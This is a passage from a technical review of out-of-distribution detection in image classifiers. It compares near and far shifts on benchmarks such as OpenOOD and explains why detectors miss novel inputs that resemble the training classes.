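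$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N_e} \sum_{j=1}^{N_e} \hat p^{\,j}(k \mid x)$$

The CLP adds this up over all known classes $\mathcal{C}_{\text{in}}$, averages over the outlier test images $\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}$ and takes the logarithm:

$$\text{CLP} = \log\left( \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{in}}} c_k(x) \right)$$

A value near zero means near-OOD, and a large negative value means far-OOD. Winkens and colleagues used five ResNet-34 classifiers.

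Suppose, with invented numbers, that cat and dog are the known classes, leopard and orange are the outliers, and two classifiers are trained on all four. For one leopard photograph, the classifiers give cat and dog combined probabilities of 0.14 and 0.10, an average of 0.12. For another leopard photograph, the average is 0.04. The mean over the two photographs is 0.08, and its natural logarithm, the CLP, is −2.5. If two orange photographs have averages of 0.0010 and 0.0002, the mean is 0.0006 and the CLP is −7.4, so leopards are much nearer than oranges. The mean can hide differences within a class, because ten leopard photographs with 0.08 each give the same CLP as one with 0.8 and nine with zero.

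The next table gives the lowest and highest CLP among the outlier classes for three pairs of datasets, alongside the groups in OpenOOD v1.5. The last column gives the AUROC of the detector that Winkens and colleagues propose, which adds a step to train the network to tell individual images apart.

| Known data | Outliers | CLP range | Winkens and colleagues | OpenOOD v1.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
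| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | near | near | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | near and far | near | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | −12.1 to −7.6 | far | far | 99.5 |

The two schemes treat the middle row differently. CIFAR-100 includes leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, but also oranges and oak trees, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10. OpenOOD labels the whole dataset near, whereas the CLP gives each class its own value. The CLP also changes when the known and novel datasets are swapped, because most CIFAR-10 classes have a close relative among CIFAR-100's hundred classes, while many CIFAR-100 classes have none among CIFAR-10's ten.

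The CLP requires labelled images of the outlier classes, so it can measure the nearness of a test set but not of an input that nobody expected. It also depends on the classifiers, since better ones would confuse fewer classes and give lower values. It is less circular than sorting by detector scores because the classifiers were trained on labelled outliers and the detector under test was not. A high CLP means that two classes are hard to tell apart even after training on both. Winkens and colleagues found that CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks were among the hardest classes to separate from CIFAR-100's buses and pickup trucks, both for the classifiers used to compute the CLP and for their own detector.

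### Generating near-OOD images

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that "near" and "far" are well defined only with a measure of nearness that doesn't depend on a model. They compare images with the training data by appearance and meaning. Near-OOD images look similar but have a different meaning, far-OOD images differ in both, and "shifted" images look different but have the same meaning.

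They generate the near images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Two further terms steer the generator. The first rewards images that produce activations in a pretrained network similar to those of real training images. The second rewards disagreement among an ensemble of classifiers trained on the known classes, measured by the mutual information

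$$\text{MI}(x) \approx H\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]$$

where $p_t$ is the set of class probabilities from classifier $t$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If one classifier is certain of "cat" and another of "dog", their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, each has an entropy of zero on its own, and the mutual information is 0.69. If both are undecided in the same way, it is zero. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues kept only images with values between 0.4 and 0.8, to avoid both images of known classes and images too unlike them.

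The strongest baseline Mukhoti and colleagues tested was the Vision Transformer, an image classifier. Four versions of it scored 7 to 9 points lower on the generated ImageNet set than on ImageNet-O, a standard set of real photographs. The best version scored 84.70% on the generated set and 91.36% on ImageNet-O. Models that did better on the generated images also broadly did better on the usual benchmarks, and Mukhoti and colleagues take this as support for their test.

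The generated images contain patches of real classes in a strange order and show no recognisable object. They are hard to detect, but it is unclear how much we can learn from them about detecting a real, coherent object such as an unseen species. The lower limit on mutual information also removes images that the ensemble agrees on, so the test would never include an unfamiliar object that every classifier confidently labels a cat. Detectors most need to catch this kind of silent failure. Both steering terms come from neural networks, so the method doesn't supply the model-independent measure that Mukhoti and colleagues say is missing.

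### Near and far covariate shift

The distinction between near and far also applies when the classes stay the same. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) train a system to detect covariate shift from a set of normal images and an unlabelled mixture of normal and shifted ones. They call a covariate shift near if $P(X)$ changes slightly and far if it changes a lot. A photo of a dog at dusk might be a near shift, and a pencil drawing of a dog a far one. Gabetni and colleagues say the distinction mainly reflects difficulty and is not a strict measure.

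They do give a formula for the difficulty. If half of the images are normal, with distribution $P^+$, and half are shifted, with distribution $P^-$, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

$$R^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \lVert P^+ - P^- \rVert_{TV}\right)$$

The total variation distance $\lVert P^+ - P^- \rVert_{TV}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A distance of 0.9 gives a minimum error of 5%, and a distance of 0.1 gives 45%.

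This measure doesn't depend on a particular model, but nobody knows the true distributions of photographs, so researchers can't calculate it directly. It also doesn't explain why near semantic shift is hard. If a zoologist can tell every leopard photograph from every cat photograph, the two sets don't overlap and the minimum error is zero. Leopards are still near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, both in OpenOOD and by their CLP, so the difficulty must come largely from what the classifier has learned.

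### Near to what?

Whether an image is near-OOD depends on the known data. Fashion-MNIST, for example, is near to handwritten digits but far from CIFAR-10. Even with the known data fixed, an unfamiliar input can be near because it looks like the training images, because its meaning is close to that of the known classes, or because a particular model can't separate it from them. The last kind of nearness can change with the model's pretraining, even if the images and labels stay the same. For their bird, car and aircraft tests, Vaze and colleagues pretrained on scene photographs instead of the usual ImageNet, because ImageNet contains some of the same classes.

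Zhang and colleagues use "near" and "hard" interchangeably, but testing whether near inputs are harder to detect requires defining the two separately. The test has to group inputs by the data or the labels, as the Semantic Shift Benchmark does. An engineer who only wants a demanding test for one model can reasonably choose datasets by detector score, provided the report calls the datasets "hard" and names the detectors.

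## How large is the gap between near and far shifts on benchmarks?

The size of the gap depends on the known classes, the detector and how researchers formed the near and far groups. The most complete measurements at the time came from OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. In most earlier papers, researchers had tested detectors mainly on data that now counts as far-OOD, and some had tuned their detectors on the test images. Zhang and colleagues tested 40 methods on four benchmarks and set aside separate images for tuning.

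### Scores on the four OpenOOD benchmarks

For the benchmarks whose known classes come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K), the team trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a publicly available pretrained ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family. Each group's score is the unweighted average over its datasets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which is more than eight times as large.

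The table gives the AUROC of six post-hoc detectors, in per cent, with the near group before the slash and the far group after it. ASH (2023), like ReAct, alters the activations near the end of the network and then computes an energy-type score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
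| Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 80.77 / 80.39 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

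On ImageNet-1K, all six detectors do better on the far group than on the near group, by 9 points for MSP and as much as 19 points for nearest-neighbour distance. On CIFAR-10, the gap is only 2 to 6 points. The detectors also rank differently on the near and far groups.

ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K use the same OOD photographs, but the gap between near and far shifts is wider on ImageNet-1K. It grows from 6.8 to 9.2 points for MSP and from 11.5 to 17.6 for ASH. This may be because an unseen object has more known classes to resemble when there are 1,000 of them instead of 200. But the two networks also differ, and the smaller one classifies its 200 classes more accurately (86% against 76%).

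Newer methods have mostly improved far-OOD detection. On ImageNet-1K, replacing MSP, which dates from 2016, with ASH raises the far AUROC by 10.5 points but the near AUROC by only 2.2. The share of far image pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order falls from 14.8% to 4.3%, while the share of near pairs falls from 24.0% to 21.8%. Zhang and colleagues plotted near against far scores on ImageNet-1K and found that near scores rise with far scores, but more slowly. They suggest that near-OOD detection is harder and that earlier researchers mostly had far-OOD datasets in mind when they designed and tested their methods.

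Their results lend some support to the second explanation, because a training change aimed at neither the near nor the far group helped the near group more. The change was AugMix, a training recipe that mixes distorted copies of each training photograph. When they applied ASH to a ResNet-50 trained this way, the near AUROC rose from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best near score in the study, and the far AUROC rose from 95.74% to 96.05%. They suggest that varied training images teach a network to rely on features of the object instead of incidental patterns. But AugMix was the best of six such recipes, and four of the others improved ASH's near score by less than one point.

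Special training methods did well only on small images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier also trained to predict image rotation scored 92.68% on near shifts and 96.62% on far shifts, ahead of every post-hoc detector. On ImageNet-1K, it scored 76.52% and 90.00%, behind ASH on both.

Resemblance to known classes may account for roughly half of the gap between OpenOOD's near and far groups on ImageNet. Some gap was bound to appear because detector scores decided the groups. The Semantic Shift Benchmark's splits don't depend on detector scores, and the maximum logit detector on a ResNet-50 loses 5.9 points between its easy and hard ImageNet splits, compared with 13.1 points between OpenOOD's far and near groups. The rest of the OpenOOD gap could come from the use of detector scores to form the groups, or from the far photographs, which differ from ImageNet in style as well as subject. The comparison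 is rough because the two easy sets contain different classes.

### Why near is not always harder

On CIFAR-100, several methods reverse the usual order and score higher on the near group than on the far group. MSP scores 2.5 points higher on the near group, a difference too large to come from chance differences in training, since scores varied by less than half a point between the three runs. Maximum logit and ReAct also score higher on the near group, although ReAct's difference of 0.4 points is within the variation between runs.

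Of the 20 post-hoc detectors in the study, nine score higher on the near group of CIFAR-100, and seven of these work from the logits. Detectors that measure distances between feature vectors all score higher on the far group, Mahalanobis distance by almost 11 points. The reversal therefore depends on the detection score as well as the images. A texture or a digit can produce an unusual feature vector, which a distance score would flag. MSP would miss the same image if the final layer still gave a confident answer, as it did for random noise in Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier.

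CIFAR-100 is also a harder classification task. The network labels 77% of the known test images correctly, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10, so it is probably unsure about many known images. That would make low confidence a weak sign of novelty for both near and far shifts, and no detector in the table reaches an AUROC of 83% on either group.

Zhang and colleagues chose the CIFAR groups by image content, and the results show that content does not determine how difficult the images will be for a given detector. On ImageNet-1K, where the groups were based on detector scores, none of the 19 post-hoc detectors did better on the near group.

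Outlier exposure produces the largest reversal on CIFAR-100, scoring 88.30% on the near group and 81.41% on the far group. The team attributes the high near score to the method's training outliers, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets.

### What a model of pixel colours can detect

High far-OOD scores may be weak evidence that a detector recognises new objects if the images also differ from the training images in simpler ways. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, tested this on the benchmarks common at the time, using a model that had no information about objects. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the CIFAR-10 pixel values in each colour channel, then scored each image by how likely its pixel values were, ignoring how the pixels were arranged.

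They measured average precision instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged images that are novel, and average precision combines its values across all thresholds. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the proportion of novel images in the test.

| Novel images for a CIFAR-10 model | Average precision of the pixel model, % |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.84 |
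| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.03 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.06 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.77 |
| iSUN scenes, resized | 99.21 |
| One CIFAR-10 class held out, average of ten trials | 11.17 |

The pixel model compared well with the methods in recent papers on four of the five older benchmarks, but it was almost useless on the held-out classes. With ten classes of equal size and one held out, guessing gives an average precision of 10%. Held-out classes share the camera, resolution and processing of the known ones, so pixel statistics are almost no help in telling them apart.

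The weak result on cropped LSUN scenes has a different cause. Many of these crops show patches of nearly uniform colour, and such images can look more typical to a pixel model than the training images do. Suppose the model has learned that a rescaled pixel value $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For new data with the same mean but standard deviation $s$, the average log-likelihood is

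$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{s^2}{2}$$

This gives −1.42 for data like the training set ($s = 1$) and −1.04 for smoother data with $s = 0.5$. The smoother images get the higher likelihood, so the detector treats them as familiar. Ahmed and Courville found that another trivial feature, a single measure of how much edge an image contains, was enough to reach an average precision of about 87.5% on the same crops.

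This exact criticism doesn't apply to OpenOOD's far groups, because Zhang and colleagues left out the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets, whose images contain obvious artefacts. But the CIFAR far groups still include digits, house numbers and textures, and Ahmed and Courville argue that simple image statistics can distinguish photographs of objects from scenes or numbers. Their pixel test did not include house numbers, so it doesn't show how much such statistics could contribute to the current far scores.

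"Detecting Semantic Anomalies" recommends testing on held-out classes, including closely related ones. It builds five small tasks from ImageNet, such as telling an unseen spider from five known spiders. Using maximum softmax probability (MSP), average precision was 21.2% for spiders, where guessing would give about 17%, and 23.9% for hounds, where guessing would give about 8%. Fungi were easier, with an average precision of 42.6%, where guessing would give about 17%. The classifiers were trained on little data and labelled only 68% of the known spiders correctly, so the spider result reflects a weak classifier as well as subtle novelty.

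### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still usually test detectors on OpenOOD's near and far groups. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, evaluates a new detector on all four benchmarks with the same networks. OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has four boards for the standard benchmarks and two for full-spectrum detection. ResNet-50 remains the common choice for ImageNet, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for testing post-hoc detectors. But many recent high scores come from other networks with much more pretraining, so a new record does not necessarily mean that the detector has improved.

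A detector from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare each image with the names of the known classes and with a list of "negative" words for other things. The next table gives its AUROC and FPR@95 on one near and one far dataset for each set of known classes.

| Known classes | Near dataset | AUROC | FPR@95 | Far dataset | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
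| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 84.16 | 60.90 | Textures | 96.74 | 18.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.19 | 60.10 | MNIST digits | 99.97 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.81 | 37.26 | MNIST digits | 100.00 | 0.00 |

On the ImageNet pair, the difference is still 12.6 points. The near figure of 84.16% is not directly comparable with the 82.16% of AugMix with ASH, because it covers only NINCO, while the older figure averages NINCO and SSB-hard. On CIFAR-100, the digits are now trivial to detect and the near dataset is not, the opposite of the pattern for MSP on a ResNet-18. One far dataset can't represent the whole group, but the contrast suggests that the earlier reversal came from the classifier and its score rather than the images themselves.

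Pretraining can also expose a network to the "unknown" classes. Several strong networks were trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K before being fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and SSB-hard's classes come from ImageNet-21K. A high near score for such a network on OpenOOD therefore partly reflects its earlier training on those classes.

**Fitting to the test datasets.** Results can also be misleading for detectors that learn part of their score from OOD images. Researchers usually fit such a detector on half of a dataset, say Textures, and test it on the other half. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares this check with a stricter one, fitting the detector on the benchmark's other OOD datasets and testing it on the one left out. Lee and Kang averaged the AUROC over all of a benchmark's OOD datasets, using 11 networks for ImageNet-1K and six architectures for CIFAR-100.

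| What the detector fits | ImageNet-1K, usual check | ImageNet-1K, dataset left out | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Linear rule on 13 summaries of the distances to known classes | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear rule on the whole feature vector | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Under the usual check, the linear rule on the feature vector gains 9.78 points on ImageNet-1K and seems almost to solve it. The gain falls to 2.52 points when the test dataset is new to the detector. On CIFAR-100, the same change turns an apparent gain of 13.67 points into a loss of 6.14. The rule has learned to recognise particular datasets. If texture photographs all lie in one direction from the ImageNet photographs, a rule that uses that direction will also detect texture photographs it has never seen, but there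 is no reason to expect it to detect an unseen bird.

Lee and Kang tested whether this was ordinary overfitting from too many parameters by increasing the fitted model from 13 parameters to about 540,000, with the same 13 summaries as input. The gap between the two checks grew by 1.61 points, but the AUROC on left-out datasets fell by only 0.34. The kind of input mattered more. The 13 summaries carry no information about which known class an image is close to. Replacing them with 13 random directions in feature space, which do carry it, made the gap several times as large on every network.

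Lee and Kang found no inflation on either benchmark when they chose a detector's single adjustable constant on OpenOOD's designated validation images. This is reassuring for ImageNet-1K in particular, because its validation images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far test sets. Researchers who fit more than one constant should report results on datasets they did not use for fitting.

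Even near-OOD datasets usually come from a different source than the known data, and a detector may exploit that difference. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by drawing a near-OOD test from ImageNet-1K's own validation photographs. An earlier project had reviewed the labels of all 50,000 photographs and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators independently examined each of these, with help from image search and AI models, and a third joined them on the disputed cases. They found that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 did show a known class, and the annotators could not agree on a label for the remaining 980.

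The team tested eight supervised networks with 21 post-hoc detectors each, and set the threshold to accept 95% of the known images. With the best detector for each network, the share of novel images wrongly accepted ranged from 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, a very large pretrained model, to 80.2% for ResNet-50. EVA02-L's rate on the new set was 3.8 times its rate on NINCO, although both datasets count as near. Given the range above, this implies a rate of about 17% to 21% on NINCO.

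These 655 photographs are an extreme sample, because the people who labelled ImageNet got every one of them wrong. Slightly more than half show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as a different breed or a sister species. The training photographs were labelled in a similar way and may contain similar mistakes, so a classifier may have learned the wrong name for some of these objects. The benchmark is therefore a better measure of performance on the hardest inputs than on typical unseen classes.

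*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) applies the near and far format to medical imaging and adds a separate group for covariate-shifted ID data. One of its benchmarks uses MIDOG, a set of 503 images of stained tissue slides in ten domains. The extra group is useful because slides of the same kind of cell can look different from one laboratory to another. A detector that flags every unfamiliar-looking slide would do well on a far-OOD test but would also send many ordinary cases back to a pathologist.

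### What the gap means at a working threshold

The table estimates FPR@95 from the ImageNet-1K scores of MSP and ASH, using the equal-spread model from the first section. As in OpenOOD, FPR@95 here measures how often known photographs are wrongly flagged as novel.

| Detector | Far group: AUROC | Far group: estimated FPR@95 | Near group: AUROC | Near group: estimated FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
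| MSP | 85.23 | 57% | 76.02 | 74% |
| ASH | 95.74 | 21% | 78.17 | 71% |

The estimates are only approximate. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports a far FPR@95 of 51.45% for MSP on a ResNet-50, about five points below the estimate, with an AUROC identical to OpenOOD's. For GEN, another score computed from the classifier's outputs, the measured rate is 35.61%, compared with the 44% estimated from its AUROC of 89.76%. Real detectors may therefore do somewhat better than the table suggests, but not by enough to change the conclusion for near-OOD inputs.

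If a species-identification service used ASH to catch 95% of photographs of unseen species, and those species were as hard to detect as OpenOOD's near group, it would also send about 70% of its photographs of known species to an expert. If the unseen species were only as hard to detect as the far group, it would send a little over 20%. Switching from MSP to ASH removes more than half of these unnecessary referrals in the far case and about 5% in the near case.

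Most operators would instead fix the number of false alarms they can accept. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, a detector that flagged images at random would let through 95% of novel ones. On the 655 photographs from Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector for ResNet-50 lets through 80%, and the classifier labels those as known classes without warning. The vision-language detector has a lower FPR@95, at 61% on the less extreme NINCO photographs and 18% on textures.

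## Why do detectors miss inputs that resemble the training classes?

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested combinations of networks and detectors on photographs of unlisted objects among ImageNet's own images, and even the best combination accepted 64% of them. Researchers have proposed four explanations for such failures. A classifier may never learn the features that would reveal a new class. Features that the new class shares with a known one may produce a high logit. In a distance score, many irrelevant differences may outweigh a small but informative one. Finally, known and new inputs may overlap, in which case no detector can fully separate them. Several of these explanations can apply to the same photograph.

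### Features the classifier never learned

Classifiers are trained only to tell their known classes apart. Ahmed and Courville give an example, which they call contrived, in which only one kind of animal in the training data has fur. A classifier can recognise that animal by the texture of its fur, ignore its shape, and still do well on test images of the same classes. Given an image of a furry animal with a different shape, such a classifier would produce a feature vector that doesn't reflect the difference.

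Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of the test images correctly. Its feature vectors for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The training task had not required the model to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

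The test is extreme because it has only three known classes and a new class that closely resembles one of them. MSP reached an average AUROC of about 89% in the open-set tests of Wang and colleagues, which had more known classes. The two figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different scores, but they suggest that a classifier with more distinctions to learn keeps more of the useful features.

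To measure the loss in larger networks, Li and colleagues took two ResNets and two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet-1K and fitted a linear classifier to the feature vectors of both known and new images. Ordinary detectors aren't fitted to both. They call this classifier the oracle and treat its remaining error (100% minus its AUROC) as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. The oracle could not cleanly separate the known images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from the larger ImageNet whose classes don't overlap in meaning with the 1,000 known ones. In a further test with larger models, the error was still above 5% for the largest, a DINOv2 network pretrained on internet-scale data.

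A linear rule can fail where a curved one succeeds, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for this error. Suppose that a single feature puts the known classes in tight clusters at −10 and 10 and the new class at 0. A linear rule can only rank inputs from low to high, which gives an AUROC of 50%, but the distance to the nearest known cluster separates the new class almost perfectly. The effect may be small in real feature vectors, which have hundreds of dimensions and so give a linear rule many more directions that could separate the classes. Still, the oracle measures only what a linear rule can extract from the features.

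If the training task leaves features out, adding a second task might make the classifier learn them. Ahmed and Courville trained classifiers to predict the angle of a rotated photograph as well as its class, reasoning that this requires attention to the whole object. Classification accuracy rose from 95.87% to 96.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.51% to 88.98% on STL-10, another ten-class dataset, and detection of held-out classes also improved. But in OpenOOD's tests, special training of this kind did well only on small images.

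### Shared features and high logits

A logit score can miss a new class even when the network has learned a feature that would expose it. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that logit-based detectors succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Many features are positive when a pattern appears in the image and zero otherwise, and the classifier gives positive weights to the features that indicate a class. A new object usually activates fewer of these features, so its highest logit is lower.

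Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier was trained on horses but not deer, and that ten features (hooves, long legs, a brown coat and so on) each add 1 to the horse logit. A horse with all ten features scores 10. A deer has eight of them and scores 8, while a house number might have one and score 1. The deer's antlers are the clearest sign that it isn't a horse, but they don't change the score unless some class gives them weight. If the other nine classes each have a logit of 2, the softmax probability of "horse" is 99.7% for the horse and 97.8% for the deer.

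Feature vectors behave much as the hypothesis predicts. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and found that images of the other four had much shorter feature vectors. In a similar experiment, Dietterich and Guyer found that about ten features exceeded an activation of 1 for known classes, compared with about six for new ones. In their plot of the feature space, the known classes form separate clusters away from the centre, and most of the new images are in the middle.

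They also tested whether the missing activity came from the object or its background. They trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object, with extra training images from ImageNet, and used seven other classes as the new ones. They then blurred the object in each known image, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. A feature whose activity fell must have responded at least partly to the object.

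Next, they calculated how much each group of features lowered the logit of a new image compared with the average for known images. For the image with the highest novelty score, object features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.2, and all the other groups together lowered it by 1.3. Across the 857 new images, these object features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. In the images with the weakest novelty signal, the same features raised the logit above the average for known images. The detector misses these images because they contain familiar patterns.

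The experiment used one small set of classes. It also can't identify features that respond only to shape, because blurring leaves an object's outline intact. Even so, it supports the hypothesis more directly than the shorter feature vectors do. It also suggests a remedy, learning features so specific to the known classes that related objects don't activate them. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes the same failure as the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes very similar new categories for familiar ones.

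Resemblance to the training classes is only part of the problem with logit scores. Li and colleagues argue that these scores measure uncertainty about which known class applies, rather than whether any known class applies. A photograph that shows objects from several ImageNet classes is in-distribution, but it makes the classifier unsure. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the in-distribution data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was around 60%.

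Classifiers also make confident mistakes on objects that look nothing alike. Li and colleagues trained a small network on automobiles and trucks, and its confidence that dogs were trucks was nearly the same as its confidence on real trucks. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did no better than chance at detecting images from "striped", a category in the Textures dataset, perhaps because stripes are a strong cue for a known class such as the zebra. Averaged over 14 models and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted 66.5% of the new images at the threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones.

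One common response is to train several classifiers, or to estimate a range of plausible weights for one classifier, and flag the inputs on which they disagree. But more training data narrows the range of plausible classifiers, so they come to agree on unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection got worse as they added training images, until it approached the result of a single classifier. They varied only the final layer, so ensembles of complete networks might still help when training data is limited.

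### Small differences among many irrelevant ones

Distance scores don't depend on the weights of the final layer, so a feature that leaves the logits unchanged can still reveal a new class. Their weakness is that they add up the deviations in every feature, including those that carry no information about novelty.

Suppose known inputs have 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the squared distance from the mean, or the sum of the squared features. Known inputs score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A near-OOD input that differs by 3 in one feature scores only 9 points more on average, less than the chance variation among known inputs.

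| New input | Features in the score | Average score, known | Average score, new | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near: shifted by 3 in one feature | all 100 | 100 | 109 | 67% |
| Far: shifted by 3 in 50 features | all 100 | 100 | 550 | nearly 100% |
| Near: shifted by 3 in one feature | only the shifted one | 1 | 10 | 97% |

The near input is easy to detect for anyone who knows where to look. With $D$ features and a total squared shift of $\Delta^2$, the AUROC is approximately

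$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{D + \Delta^2}}\right)$$

$\Delta^2$ is 9 for the near input and 450 for the far one. If the network had 1,000 features instead of 100, the near input's AUROC would fall to about 56%, even though the informative feature would separate it from the training data just as well as before.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a real network. They split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the new data. The new images were farther from the class means than the known ones only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions the two groups were about equally far away, and these directions contributed so much of the total distance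 that the AUROC was only 75%.

Their fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance that ignores the classes. If $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the training feature vectors taken together, the score is

$$S_{\text{RMD}} = \min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c) \;-\; (h - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h - \mu_0)$$

A direction in which all the known classes have the same mean contributes almost equally to both terms, so its contributions nearly cancel. A direction that separates the known classes contributes less to the second term than to the first, because $\Sigma_0$ includes the spread between classes. Suppose the variance in such a direction is 1 within each class and 10 overall. If an input lies 3 from the nearest class mean and 4 from the overall mean, the direction adds $9 - 16/10 = 7.4$ to its score.

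In the 100-feature example, if the known classes are widely spaced in the shifted feature and identical in the other 99, the subtraction cancels those 99 and brings the AUROC back close to 97%. If the known classes are also identical in the shifted feature, the subtraction cancels that feature too, and the score is no better than chance. The relative distance therefore relies on new classes differing from the known ones in the same directions in which the known ones differ from each other. This would not hold for a horse classifier with an unused antler feature.

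The assumption holds well enough for the relative distance to improve detection with ordinary networks. On OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet-1K, it has an AUROC of 76.99%, compared with 55.44% for the plain distance, but this only brings distance scores level with logit scores such as MSP. With networks trained from scratch, Ren and colleagues used it to raise the AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 53.10% to 68.98% on a benchmark of genomic sequences.

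The plain distance can also become a worse detector as a classifier improves. In the genomics network, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, but the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy.

The correction helps much less on pretrained networks after fine-tuning on the known classes. For a fine-tuned Vision Transformer, Ren and colleagues measured 93.09% with the relative distance and 94.42% with the plain one on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. They conjecture that fine-tuning leaves few irrelevant features to remove. Li and colleagues also found little or no gain from the relative distance with Vision Transformers on ImageNet, though it did help ResNets.

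But their results contradict the conjecture, because irrelevant directions still caused large errors in the Vision Transformers. Li and colleagues calculated the main directions of variation from known and new images together, then kept the number of directions, between 32 and 256, that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. The AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the Vision Transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap between the plain distance and the oracle. So the networks had learned the useful features, but the irrelevant ones dominated the score.

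A real detector can't select directions this way, because the selection uses the new images. The selected directions also don't transfer, since the 32 that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on the nature photographs of iNaturalist. Lee and Kang found the same problem with rules fitted to whole feature vectors.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give another reason for the plain distance's uneven results. The lengths of feature vectors vary strongly, which violates the score's assumption that features are normally distributed. Scaling every feature vector to length one consistently improved Mahalanobis-based scores across 44 models. Some of the plain distance's poor performance may therefore come from a bad fit to the known data rather than from irrelevant directions. The result also limits how much weight to put on the shorter feature vectors of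 new objects, because length is useful for logit scores but a distance score can do better without it.

### When known and new inputs overlap

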